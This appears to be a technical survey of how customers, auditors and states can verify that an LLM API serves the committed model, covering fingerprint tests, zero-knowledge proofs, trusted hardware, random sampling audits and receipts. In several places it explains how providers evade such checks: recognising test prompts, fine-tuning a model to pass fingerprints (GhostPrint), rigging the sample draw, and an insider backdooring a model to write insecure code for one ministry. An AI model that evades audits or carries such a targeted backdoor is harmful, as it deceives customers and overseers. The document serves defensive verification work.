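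Averages can also hide rare changes. A provider that changes one "no" to "yes" in a long response barely affects the batch's score. The changed token may have a large gap, but so do some tokens in honest output. When Karvonen and colleagues checked honest output from an A100 on an H200, about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 4.

Token-DiFR also requires the auditor to know exactly how the provider samples. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a check in which the provider records what happened to each token, but they haven't tested it.

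Ong and colleagues warn that customers could also cheat, by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors and then accusing an honest provider when its fingerprint fails.

### Hiding the test inside an encrypted request

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on systems that let a provider run a model on a prompt without being able to read it. The user adds three test tokens at random positions, arranged so that they don't affect the answer, and the provider can't tell which tokens they are. A trusted party has already computed the correct model's scores for these tokens, so the user doesn't need the weights.

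The scores identify a model very precisely. Across Llama and Qwen models, honest runs differed by at most 11 on Pal and colleagues' distance measure. One step of fine-tuning produced a difference of at least 471, and 8-bit quantization at least 3,499.

A provider that skips one random token of a 100-token prompt has a 97% chance of missing the test tokens, although this saves little computation. A second version therefore adds one of 100 noise patterns to the whole prompt, and a small trained model identifies the pattern at each position with about 99% accuracy. The provider passes only if the pattern is identified correctly at every position. If errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time, so the rule would have to allow some errors.

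The second version takes about 22 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B on an A100. Pal and colleagues compare this with 370 seconds for zkLLM, but FlashProve has since made proofs much faster. Its main advantage now is privacy, which holds only if the two servers that share the computation don't collude.

### Who could hold the secret weights

Only the developer can run DiFR or TOPLOC on a closed model unless it shares the weights. An outside auditor would also need the prompts and seeds, and the prompts may contain customers' private conversations. The developer could give an auditor access in three ways:

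| Arrangement | Main risk for the developer | Main risk for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor works on the developer's premises | The auditor's staff could leak secrets | The developer could interfere with the auditor's machine |
| A government facility keeps a copy | Spies or officials could steal or misuse the weights | Customers and foreign governments may not trust the facility |
| A sealed machine runs the check and reports only the result | A flaw in the machine could expose the weights | Whoever has physical access could tamper with the machine |

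Developers would probably find an on-site check easiest to accept, because the weights never leave the building. The auditor should bring its own computer and software, since the developer's machine could be rigged to report a match. Cankaya's imitation of GPU rounding would help by letting the auditor use an ordinary server, which is easier to bring and inspect than a rack of GPUs.

A government facility could run checks all year without asking the developer for access each time. But it would be a second place where someone could steal the weights, and every new release would need another secure transfer.

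A sealed machine, which could be a TEE or a computer that both sides inspect before locking it, would keep the weights and prompts from the auditor's staff. If the machine is in the developer's building, physical attacks such as TEE.fail become a concern again. Guards from both sides or a neutral site would reduce this risk.

In all three arrangements, the developer could give the auditor false records. For example, it could answer customers with a cheaper model, rerun their requests on the final checkpoint and hand over only the second set of responses. The auditor therefore needs evidence of what customers actually received, such as copies from the customers or signed responses. Other customers still have to trust the auditor's report, because they can't repeat the check.

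With open weights, anyone who has suitable hardware can do the check. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 output tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, so they didn't need a seed. Groq's responses were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's fitted the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this test by using the right model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests.

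## Spot checks through the API alone

Most customers don't have the weights, and most providers don't send seeds or activation fingerprints. Customers can still send prompts to the endpoint and compare its responses with those of a reference copy of the model that they trust. Such a test often costs less than a dollar and doesn't need the provider's cooperation. But it compares only behaviour, so it can't by itself link an endpoint to the final commitment.

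### Comparing two sets of responses

Because of random sampling, two honest endpoints can answer the same prompt differently, so a customer has to compare distributions. P(y | x) is the probability that the reference answers prompt x with y, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the endpoint does. In a two-sample test, the customer collects responses from both and works out how likely the observed difference would be if P and Q were equal.

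Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity score k, which counts the positions where two responses to the same prompt have the same token:

*MMD = average k(reference, reference) + average k(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 · average k(reference, endpoint)*

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. For example, suppose the prompt is "The weather is" and each side answers three times:

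| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| sunny today | rainy today |
| sunny again | rainy again |
| sunny now | rainy now |

Any two reference responses share one word, and so do any two endpoint responses. Three of the nine reference-endpoint pairs share a word. The MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2/3 = 4/3.

To judge whether 4/3 is large, the customer shuffles the six responses into two new groups of three and recomputes the MMD. There are 20 ways to do this. Only the original grouping and the same grouping with the sides swapped give 4/3, while the others give 2/9 or −8/9. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%. This is above the usual 5% threshold even though the two sides' responses about the weather never match, so real tests need more responses.

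Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage, and sampled ten responses per prompt. The test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. APIs often return plain text instead of separate tokens, so the test has to compare characters, which is harder. The table shows how often the character version detected various substitutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

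| Substitute | Detected |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| 4-bit version | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Watermarked version | 32% |
| 8-bit version | 7% |

The test flags up to 5% of honest endpoints by design, so 7% is hardly better than chance. It was more sensitive to fine-tuning. After 42 training steps on programming examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

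In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four Llama models. They accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's weights at full or 16-bit precision, and still flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models and Amazon's for three. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, although the test can't show why. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and add that no audited company saw the results before publication.

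### Ranking one response per prompt

Model Equality Testing (MET) sends each prompt several times, which a provider might notice. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The customer runs the reference model locally to generate 100 responses to the same prompt, then scores these and the endpoint's response. The score depends on how highly the reference model ranked each token among the possible next tokens, so a response full of unlikely tokens gets a high score.

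The customer then finds where the endpoint's response falls among the other 100. If it scores higher than 62 of them, its position is 0.62. An honest endpoint's response is another draw from the same distribution, so over many prompts its positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a substitute tends to produce tokens that the reference ranks low, its positions cluster near 1. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions are from an even spread.

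Zhu and colleagues tried this with 100 ordinary user prompts per audit. They varied the substitute's share of the responses from none to all and averaged the power over these shares. For 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test's average power was 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for MET. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions. The rank test did much better against hidden prompts meant to disable a model's safety training, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

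Zhu and colleagues also found that MET can flag an endpoint over a trivial difference. It flagged Hugging Face's Mistral 7B endpoint in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each response. When they restored the space, MET flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. The rank test didn't have this problem, but it needs the reference model's token probabilities, so in practice it works only for open-weight models.

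### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF*, the audit method for relays, needs only text from the endpoint and the reference. It uses facts that a model barely knows. For example, far fewer models agree on the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane than on that of water, and GPT-5.4 repeatedly gives 126 °C. A wrong answer works as well as a right one if the model gives it consistently, because the auditor only compares the endpoint's answers with the reference's.

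An audit has four steps:

1. The auditor prompts the reference model to propose obscure numerical facts from fields such as chemistry and astronomy.
2. The auditor asks about each fact several times under different settings and keeps the questions with stable answers. A small, cheap model usually answers them too, and the auditor drops the questions on which it agrees with the reference.
3. The auditor asks the reference the remaining questions again, to measure how often it contradicts its earlier answers.
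4. The auditor asks the endpoint the same questions and flags it if it gives too many different answers.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the auditor had 224 questions, and the reference's answers were contradictory on three. With 99% confidence, the reference's true contradiction rate is below about 4.4%, so an honest endpoint should differ from it on at most ten questions on average. The auditor flagged one reseller that differed on 30. Another differed on 12, which could be chance.

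Across 16 production endpoints, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by models that were cheaper or in the same price tier. It flagged none of the 16 honest controls, and none of another 28 in September 2026. Zero false alarms in 44 controls is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6%, if the controls are independent. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions exist.

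KBF flagged none of nine endpoints that served 4-bit or 8-bit versions of the advertised model. This may suit a customer who only wants to know that a relay isn't selling a different model, but a verifier who wants evidence about the weights behind C would count all nine as misses.

### Honest endpoints that fail

A hidden system prompt changes what a model writes without changing its weights. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that MET wrongly flagged 67% of unmodified models given such prompts, and the rank test wrongly flagged 53%. In KBF's own comparison, which also varied the temperature and added retrieved documents, MET flagged 29 of 30 honest set-ups. KBF flagged none of them and detected all 60 substitutions.

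AgentProv avoids most of these false alarms by comparing which tools a model chooses. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and records which one the model picks. After 50 attempts in each of 20 situations, the choices distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models. Under hidden prompts, the false-alarm rate was 7%. The method also works when an API returns tool calls but no text.

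*API-TAIL* instead calibrates its test on many honest configurations. It scores how improbable each response is under the claimed model and finds the temperature at which the batch looks most typical. This removes shifts that affect every response, such as those from a hidden prompt. It then counts the responses that still look improbable, because a substitute model used for only a few requests leaves individual outliers.

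Calibrating a test to tolerate honest variation can make it miss real substitutions. When MET and the rank test had to accept the same range of honest configurations, neither detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. *API-TAIL* detected one at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest commercial endpoints. Its worst result was on a plausible way to cheat, serving an older release in place of the final checkpoint. When answers from Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer, replaced some of those from its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, with the providers' default settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the substitution at 10% of requests and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

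### How a dishonest provider can evade the tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines tests against four provider strategies: quantizing the model, randomly mixing in a substitute, recognising test prompts, and withholding information such as token probabilities.

| Test | Against a quantized model | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to recognise a model's style | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing | Needs many responses for training |
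| Asking the model its name | Reveals only the family or developer | A hidden prompt can supply a false name, and the questions are easy to recognise |
| MET | Very weak for smaller models, better for larger ones | Close to chance when the substitute answers 20% of requests |
| Benchmark scores | Nearly the same as the original's | The provider can send known questions to the real model, or hide the temperature |
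| Comparing token probabilities | Can detect it | The provider can withhold the probabilities |

Benchmarks are a poor test for quantization because a good quantized model loses little accuracy. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

Token probabilities reveal much smaller changes, but the customer needs a reference model and has to allow for differences between GPUs and serving programs. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Nebius and Mistral didn't return token probabilities. Comparing outputs with random sampling switched off doesn't solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts this way to several APIs and to their own copies of two models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

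Newer tests handle mixing better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which asks a model for random numbers or strings because models produce these with characteristic biases. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms, for models that a pilot test could tell apart. If it already had samples from the substitute, it could also estimate the substitute's share of requests to within four percentage points. KBF needs two rounds of questions to detect mixing 95% of the time, and a budget substitute must handle at least 15 to 34% of requests, depending on the models.

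IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that advertised the same model, because of differences in quantization and GPU code, whereas KBF tolerates most such differences. If IRIS flags an endpoint and KBF doesn't, the endpoint may be serving a quantized copy of the right model, or the right model on different hardware.

Providers can defeat any of these tests if they recognise the requests and send them to the genuine model, so an auditor also has to hide the tests among ordinary traffic.

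### What audits of resellers found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) is a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Between September and December 2025, they audited three popular services, testing eight models on each.

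Their main test was LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. MET also rejected most of the service and benchmark combinations they tried.

To check their methods, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints whose real models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. MET wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. LLMmap did worse in KBF's tests, where it misidentified 5 of 16 honest endpoints, so some of the 11 failures may be false alarms.

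The GPT-5 result is also hard to take literally. The two suspicious endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably score much lower. The services may have used another substitute or switched between models, but the fingerprint can't distinguish between these explanations.

All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. If so, the services would also have passed a check that covered only the weights.

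*KBF* audited 42 endpoints on 11 reseller platforms and flagged 12, 10 of which claimed to serve Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The audit flagged the cheaper version on five of these platforms and the more expensive version on one. However, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, so paying more is not reliable protection.

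### What a pass is worth

A pass means the test didn't find enough evidence of a difference. How strong a pass is as evidence depends on the test's power. With MET at the 5% level, an honest endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B passes about 95% of the time and an 8-bit version 93% of the time, so a pass barely helps distinguish them. The 4-bit version almost never passes, so a pass is strong evidence that the endpoint isn't serving that version.

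More samples help only if the prompts trigger behavior that differs between the served model and the final checkpoint. Suppose a provider fine-tunes the final checkpoint to write insecure code whenever a prompt names a certain company, which happens in one prompt in 10,000. An audit with 200 ordinary prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt, and a single odd response probably wouldn't make the endpoint fail the audit. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave traces in responses to unrelated prompts, but a provider trying to hide the change could also train the model to behave like the original on all other prompts. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite an attack called GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests.

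### Tying the reference to the final commitment

These tests provide evidence about C only if the reference responses come from the weights that open C. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a model name given by a third-party host is only a claim, and the same applies to the name of the reference endpoint.

KBF and Zhang and colleagues use official APIs as references, and so does AgentProv for OpenAI's models. This makes sense for a customer who suspects a reseller. But if the developer's own API serves a substitute, a reseller that forwards every request to it passes the test. The match shows only that the two endpoints behave alike. To connect the result to a training lineage, a verifier can obtain the reference responses in one of these ways:

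- **From public weights.** The verifier downloads the checkpoint, confirms that it opens C and generates the responses. MET and the rank test already use public weights for open models, so only the check against C is missing.
- **Under attestation.** For a closed model, the developer sets up one machine in a TEE with weights that lead back to C. The machine answers the verifier's prompts and signs the answers, and the developer's other servers can run without a TEE. The verifier can encrypt the prompts so that the developer doesn't learn the questions.
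- **Under proof.** The developer proves that the committed weights produced each reference response. KBF suits this best because it needs a few hundred short answers and can take the model's first choice of token, which is what FlashProve proves. If the answers contain 3,000 tokens and each token needs a nine-second proof, the proofs take 7.5 GPU-hours. The rank test would need proofs for 10,000 sampled responses.

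With proofs, the developer sees the questions and could recognise them when they later arrive at the API. A proven integer model would also skew the calibration. It always gives the same answer to a question, so KBF's third step would find no contradictions and the auditor would set the limit too low. The auditor might then flag an honest endpoint for ordinary rounding differences. Running an honest floating-point copy on an attested machine would give a more realistic limit.

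A committed reference also makes changes over time easier to interpret. The reference endpoint for GLM-5 contradicted its stored answers on 4.2% of KBF's questions in March 2026 and on 16.5% by September. With only an API as the reference, an auditor can't tell whether the weights, the hidden prompt or the serving software changed. If the auditor could generate new answers from the weights behind C and they still matched the old ones, the change would have to be in what the endpoint now serves or how.

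## How much traffic to check, and how to combine the methods

A busy endpoint sends out millions of responses a day, and proving or rerunning all of them would take too much compute, so a verifier can check a random sample. The rarer the substitutions the verifier wants to catch, the larger the sample must be. The sample is useful only if the provider can't predict or influence which responses are chosen.

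### The chance of missing every substitute

Suppose a provider uses a substitute model for a fraction f of its responses, and the verifier checks k responses chosen at random. As with sampled blocks within one response, the chance of missing every substitute is

*(1 − f)ᵏ*

If a provider answers one million requests a day through an endpoint and proves 0.1% of them, it generates 1,000 proofs a day. With FlashProve, a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the request, so 1,000 proofs take as much as serving about 72,000 more requests. This adds about 7.2% to the provider's GPU time, or 9.5% at the top of the range that Pogorelec gives.

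| Share of responses substituted | Substitutes per million | Chance that 1,000 proofs miss them all | Proofs needed for a 95% chance of detection | GPU time those proofs add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | Practically zero | 29 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.004% | 299 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | About 30,000 | 216% |
| One response | 1 | 99.9% | 950,000 | 6,840% |

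*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sample size depends on f and the desired confidence, not on total traffic. An endpoint with 100 million requests a day could make the same 1,000 proofs for only 0.07% more GPU time. But if it substituted 0.01% of its responses, that would be 10,000 substituted responses a day, compared with 100 at an endpoint with 1 million requests a day.

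The formula assumes that a check always recognises a substitute. If it does so only with probability d, the chance that k checks all fail to detect substitution is (1 − fd)ᵏ. In Guo and colleagues' example, f = 10% and d = 1%, so a 95% chance of detection takes about 3,000 checks. The same correction applies to a proof that samples only parts of a response, such as Lim and Yong's.

### Why rare substitution is the hard case

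Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money and therefore cheats on at least 10% of requests. This is reasonable for ordinary fraud, because a provider that answers 0.01% of requests with a model costing a tenth as much saves only 0.009% of its computing bill, which is hardly worth the risk.

Someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need to save money, so they can target only a few requests. Suppose an insider fine-tunes a copy of the final checkpoint to leave security holes in code it writes for one government ministry. The copy costs as much to run as the original and answers 100 of the day's million requests. A single security hole in the right program may be enough. Each day, the 1,000 proofs have about a 90% chance of missing all 100 responses. If the insider continues for a month, the chance of detection rises to 95%, but by then the ministry may have installed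 the code.

A verifier who knows which requests are most likely to be answered by a substitute model can sample those more heavily. If the ministry sends 2,000 requests a day, proving 100 of them misses all the substitutes only about 0.6% of the time. Jin and colleagues suggest a similar strategy for checking blocks within one computation. This depends on the verifier guessing the target correctly, so some checks should be kept for the rest of the traffic. Letting customers demand proofs of their own responses also helps, since a ministry knows that it's a likely target.

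### What the formula takes for granted

A provider that can't forge a proof can still manipulate how the sample is taken. In the following cases, it substitutes 1% of its responses and faces 1,000 checks.

#### Committing before the draw

The provider has to commit to every request and response before anyone chooses the sample. Otherwise it can rerun the sampled requests on the final checkpoint and present the new answers as the originals. It would then pass every check, even if a different model had answered all its customers. The provider can make this commitment by publishing the root of a hash tree over each hour's traffic. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a design for inference on many independent servers in which sampling starts only after all the commitments are public.

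#### Drawing the sample fairly

If a hash of the traffic record determines the sample, the provider can again retry random values until the sample contains no substitutes. This takes an average of about 23,000 attempts, which a computer can finish in seconds. A verifier with sole control of the draw could also abuse it, for example by repeatedly selecting a competitor's prompts or by warning a friendly provider.

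The provider and the verifier can draw the sample together. After committing to its traffic, the provider publishes the hash of a secret random number. The verifier then announces a number, the provider reveals its secret, and the two numbers together determine the sample. If either side picks its number at random, the other can't control the sample. But the provider learns the sample first and might refuse to reveal its number, so a refusal has to count as a failed audit.

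#### Making audits look like ordinary traffic

An auditor that sends its own requests has to look like a normal customer, as it must in tests through the API. In Guo and colleagues' system, the auditor reveals itself only after it has received the response and the commitment.

If the provider served a substitute model only to one ministry, even a well-disguised auditor wouldn't receive responses from it. Sampling customers' real requests would catch the substitution and needs no disguise. But those prompts are private, so either the customers have to agree to share them or the provider has to produce proofs that don't reveal them.

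#### Receipts that customers can show

Customers can expose a false or incomplete traffic record if they hold receipts, which are signed statements containing hashes of the request and the response. *AEX* (2026) proposes adding such statements to the responses of existing APIs. Relays would also sign a record of any changes they make to a request or response, so a customer could trace a response through several companies.

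A receipt is only the provider's own statement, as Song objects, but it prevents the provider from changing its account later. Suppose 5% of customers run software that compares their receipts with the provider's published record. If the provider has left out or altered 100 responses, the chance that nobody notices is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, provided that the affected customers are as likely to check as the others. Many more customers can check receipts than proofs, because each comparison takes only a few hashes.

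*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a billing scheme in which the customer and the provider both sign. The customer signs a commitment to the private prompt, the agreed terms and a fresh random number, so the provider can't invent requests. If there is a broker between them, the broker and the provider both sign each handover. *Pirateship* (2026), a ledger for TEEs, lets a customer get a receipt showing that an audit has covered their transaction and use it to convince other customers.

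#### Penalties for missing proofs

A provider that can't prove a response may say that the record was lost or the prover crashed. If the rules excuse up to ten missing proofs in 1,000, a provider that substitutes 1% of its responses and withholds the proofs it can't make would pass about 58% of the time. An honest provider can repeat a failed proof, so allowing more time is safer than excusing missing proofs. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* sets a response deadline for each request and treats the audit as incomplete if required evidence is still missing.

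The penalty also has to outweigh the gain. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) calculates when a server is better off doing the computation than skipping it. If servers don't collude, the condition is

*p > C / (R + S)*

where p is the probability of a check, C the cost of the computation, R the payment and S the penalty. Suppose a response costs one cent to compute and sells for two. If the verifier checks 0.1% of responses, R + S has to exceed $10, so the penalty must be more than $9.98 per bad response. A provider could easily afford to put up a deposit of that size.

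The insider who targets the ministry has a different motive. If someone pays $1 million for one tampered response, the penalty would have to be about $1 billion by the same reasoning. So fines can deter a provider from saving money with a cheaper model, but they probably can't deter sabotage.

### A sampling audit that has been built

Guo and colleagues built a prototype on vLLM. The provider first publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of the model. An audit then works as follows:

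1. The auditor sends a request that looks like any other.
2. The provider answers with its normal software and records the model's scores each time it picks a token or chooses which sub-networks to use. It returns a hash of this record with the response.
3. The auditor reveals itself and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model through the same choices and proves how far its scores are from the recorded ones.

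Measuring the distance between results means they don't have to be identical, because ordinary rounding produces only small differences. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at 0.017% of positions with honest 16-bit serving, 1.7% with an 8-bit version, and 11% when Llama 3 8B answered instead.

The auditor flags a response if too many positions exceed a threshold. With thresholds set to flag fewer than one honest response in 100,000, the test caught 42 to 99% of responses from smaller models but only 1.3 to 10.3% of those from 8-bit versions. Guo and colleagues had to extrapolate that false-alarm rate because they tested only a few thousand honest responses and flagged none.

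They propose running 3,000 audits a day and failing the provider on any day when four or more responses are flagged. An honest provider would fail less than once in ten million days. A provider that served an 8-bit version for 10% of requests would fail on at least 30% of days, so its chance of passing every day for a month would be at most about 0.002%.

Recording the scores lowers throughput by 0.3 to 1% and takes about 1 kB per token. A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as serving the request. Guo and colleagues call this overhead negligible because they assume that fewer than one request in 100,000 is audited. At 3,000 audits a day, that assumption holds only if the provider serves more than 300 million requests a day.

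The paper presents the method as independent of trusted hardware, but its prototype generates proofs in an Intel TDX enclave, so a provider that had extracted the machine's signing key could forge them. A zero-knowledge proof would remove this weakness, but the reference model uses floating-point arithmetic, which most provers can't handle directly.

The test also can't reliably detect rare cheating. If a provider served an 8-bit version for 0.01% of requests and each check caught 1% of such responses, a million audits would catch one on average and could produce up to ten false alarms.

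### Combining the methods

#### Attestation for every response, proofs for a sample

Proofs of randomly chosen responses check the hardware attestations. If a provider forged attestations and substituted 1% of its responses, 1,000 such proofs would almost certainly expose it. The verifier can therefore rule out large-scale substitution without trusting the chip maker or the people with access to the servers.

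The verifier still has to trust the hardware to rule out rare substitution. A provider that used its forged key for only 100 responses a day would pass that day's proofs 90% of the time. But combining the hardware with proofs is stronger than using proofs alone, because the provider has to defeat the hardware before it can cheat.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes such a design for AI services on blockchains. A server runs the model in a TEE and attaches an attestation to the response. The customer accepts the response provisionally, subject to later random checks and a dispute procedure. According to dcolley, provisional acceptance takes under a second and the random checks are zero-knowledge proofs.

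The provider has to serve an integer model or use a prover that allows for rounding, such as Song's. Providers that serve the model on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips can't use this combination because, as Song notes, the attestation it relies on doesn't extend to those chips.

#### Proofs only for high-stakes responses

A hospital might want a proof for advice about a rare drug interaction, but not for a rewritten email. With a proof, it doesn't have to trust a chip maker or an auditor for that response, or hope that a random check included it. It still has to trust the provider for every response without a proof.

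The hospital should ask for the proof only after it has the answer, because if it marks important requests in advance, the provider can run the final checkpoint for those alone. The provider therefore has to keep a record of every response until the deadline for requesting a proof has passed. At Guo and colleagues' 1 kB per token, the records for a million 1,000-token responses a day would take up 1 TB a day, which is affordable for a few weeks. The hospital must also be able to wait for the proof before it acts on the advice.

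#### API tests as an alarm

Tests through the API are cheap enough to run every day. If a test flags the endpoint, the verifier can demand proofs for a sample of the responses the provider has already committed to, including any that customers found odd.

Suppose the test wrongly flags an honest endpoint on 5% of days, or about 18 times a year, and each alarm triggers 1,000 proofs. For the endpoint with a million daily requests, these false alarms add about 0.4% to the year's GPU time, compared with 7.2% for running 1,000 proofs every day. The verifier can then base any accusation on the proofs, which refer directly to the final commitment, rather than on the statistical test or the official API that served as its reference.

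But the verifier still relies on the test to detect problems. These tests often miss quantization and rare substitution, so a verifier who cares about either should also require some proofs at random.

#### Reruns by an auditor

An auditor who holds the weights can check far more responses than a prover can. Rerunning a response takes about a fifth to a third of the GPU time needed to generate it. Karvonen and colleagues note that if the seed is shared, an auditor can check any logged request afterwards.

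Rerunning the sampled responses and proving only the suspicious ones greatly reduces the computation needed to find rare substitution. In the example with 100 substitutes in a million responses, checking about 30,000 gives a 95% chance of including at least one substitute. Rerunning those 30,000 adds about 1% to the provider's GPU time. If 1% of honest responses look suspicious because of rounding, the provider must also prove about 300 of them, which adds 2.2%. The total is just over 3%, compared with 216% for proving all 30,000. The saving depends on being able to detect a substitute by rerunning a single response, which is harder if the substitute changes only a few tokens.

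Reruns remove the need to trust a chip maker, as long as the auditor uses a machine it controls. With the proofs, nobody has to take the auditor's word for an accusation. But customers still have to trust the auditor when it reports that everything matched, and the developer has to trust it with the weights.

In *EigenAI*, independent parties rerun only contested responses, and a cheating operator loses a deposit. Without disputes, this costs about as much as ordinary serving. However, at least one honest party has to be watching, and disputes take time. In a related system from the company ORA, parties have about seven days to raise a dispute, according to dcolley.

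### What an international agreement would require

States that distrust each other would need stricter versions of these checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study rules for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. One possible rule would require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model in service is the one that passed. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning a random sample of prompts and requiring every model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. That requirement would create the same link between lineage and endpoint that a customer wants.

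The inspected state would have to account for all its large-scale computing, since a sample from an incomplete record can't reveal what the state left out. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each job and keep a count, so inspectors could tell if a certificate was missing. Inspectors could also compare the declared work with the computing time available. If 1,000 chips ran for a day and the declared jobs account for only 20,000 of the 24,000 chip-hours, the state has to explain the other 4,000. The comparison is imprecise, because a job may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of a chip's capacity. It also covers only data centres inspectors know about.

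Inspectors would also have to read the serving code or test it for hidden switches, because a state could submit code that sends safety-related questions to a safer model. Rerunning that code would reproduce every answer exactly, so a match would prove nothing about which model answers the other questions.

Secrecy is harder to preserve when verifying an international agreement than in a commercial audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) regards the need for access to code as a major drawback of reruns, because governments may come to guard such information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record data centre traffic and give inspectors only signed hashes. The inspectors later select a random part of the record, and the state enters it into a secure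 environment for checking. The design is at an early stage, and a forum post about it, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, invites readers to look for flaws before anyone tests it against attacks in a laboratory. Zero-knowledge proofs could keep even the selected data hidden, and Anthropic lists checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use.

States may also distrust the chips, especially if a rival's companies designed them. Baker and colleagues expect that the security features of current AI chips could be circumvented, so they recommend up to six largely independent kinds of evidence: the chips' own security features, recordings of network traffic, measurements such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start first because much of the technology is unbuilt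 or untested.

An agreement also has to specify what happens when a check fails. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for AI. For ambiguous results, they propose steps that begin with a request for clarification and can escalate to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the computers or partial penalties.

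The number of responses to check depends on the rule. If an agreement limits the total amount of computing, inspectors can miss 0.01% of the traffic, because that little computing wouldn't be enough to train a large model. If it bans answers that help someone build a biological weapon, one missed response could be a disaster. Baker and colleagues face a similar problem with training records, where a state might join parts of different training runs and leave only a few suspicious transitions. Random samples would probably miss these, so they recommend running a test that takes little computing on every segment.
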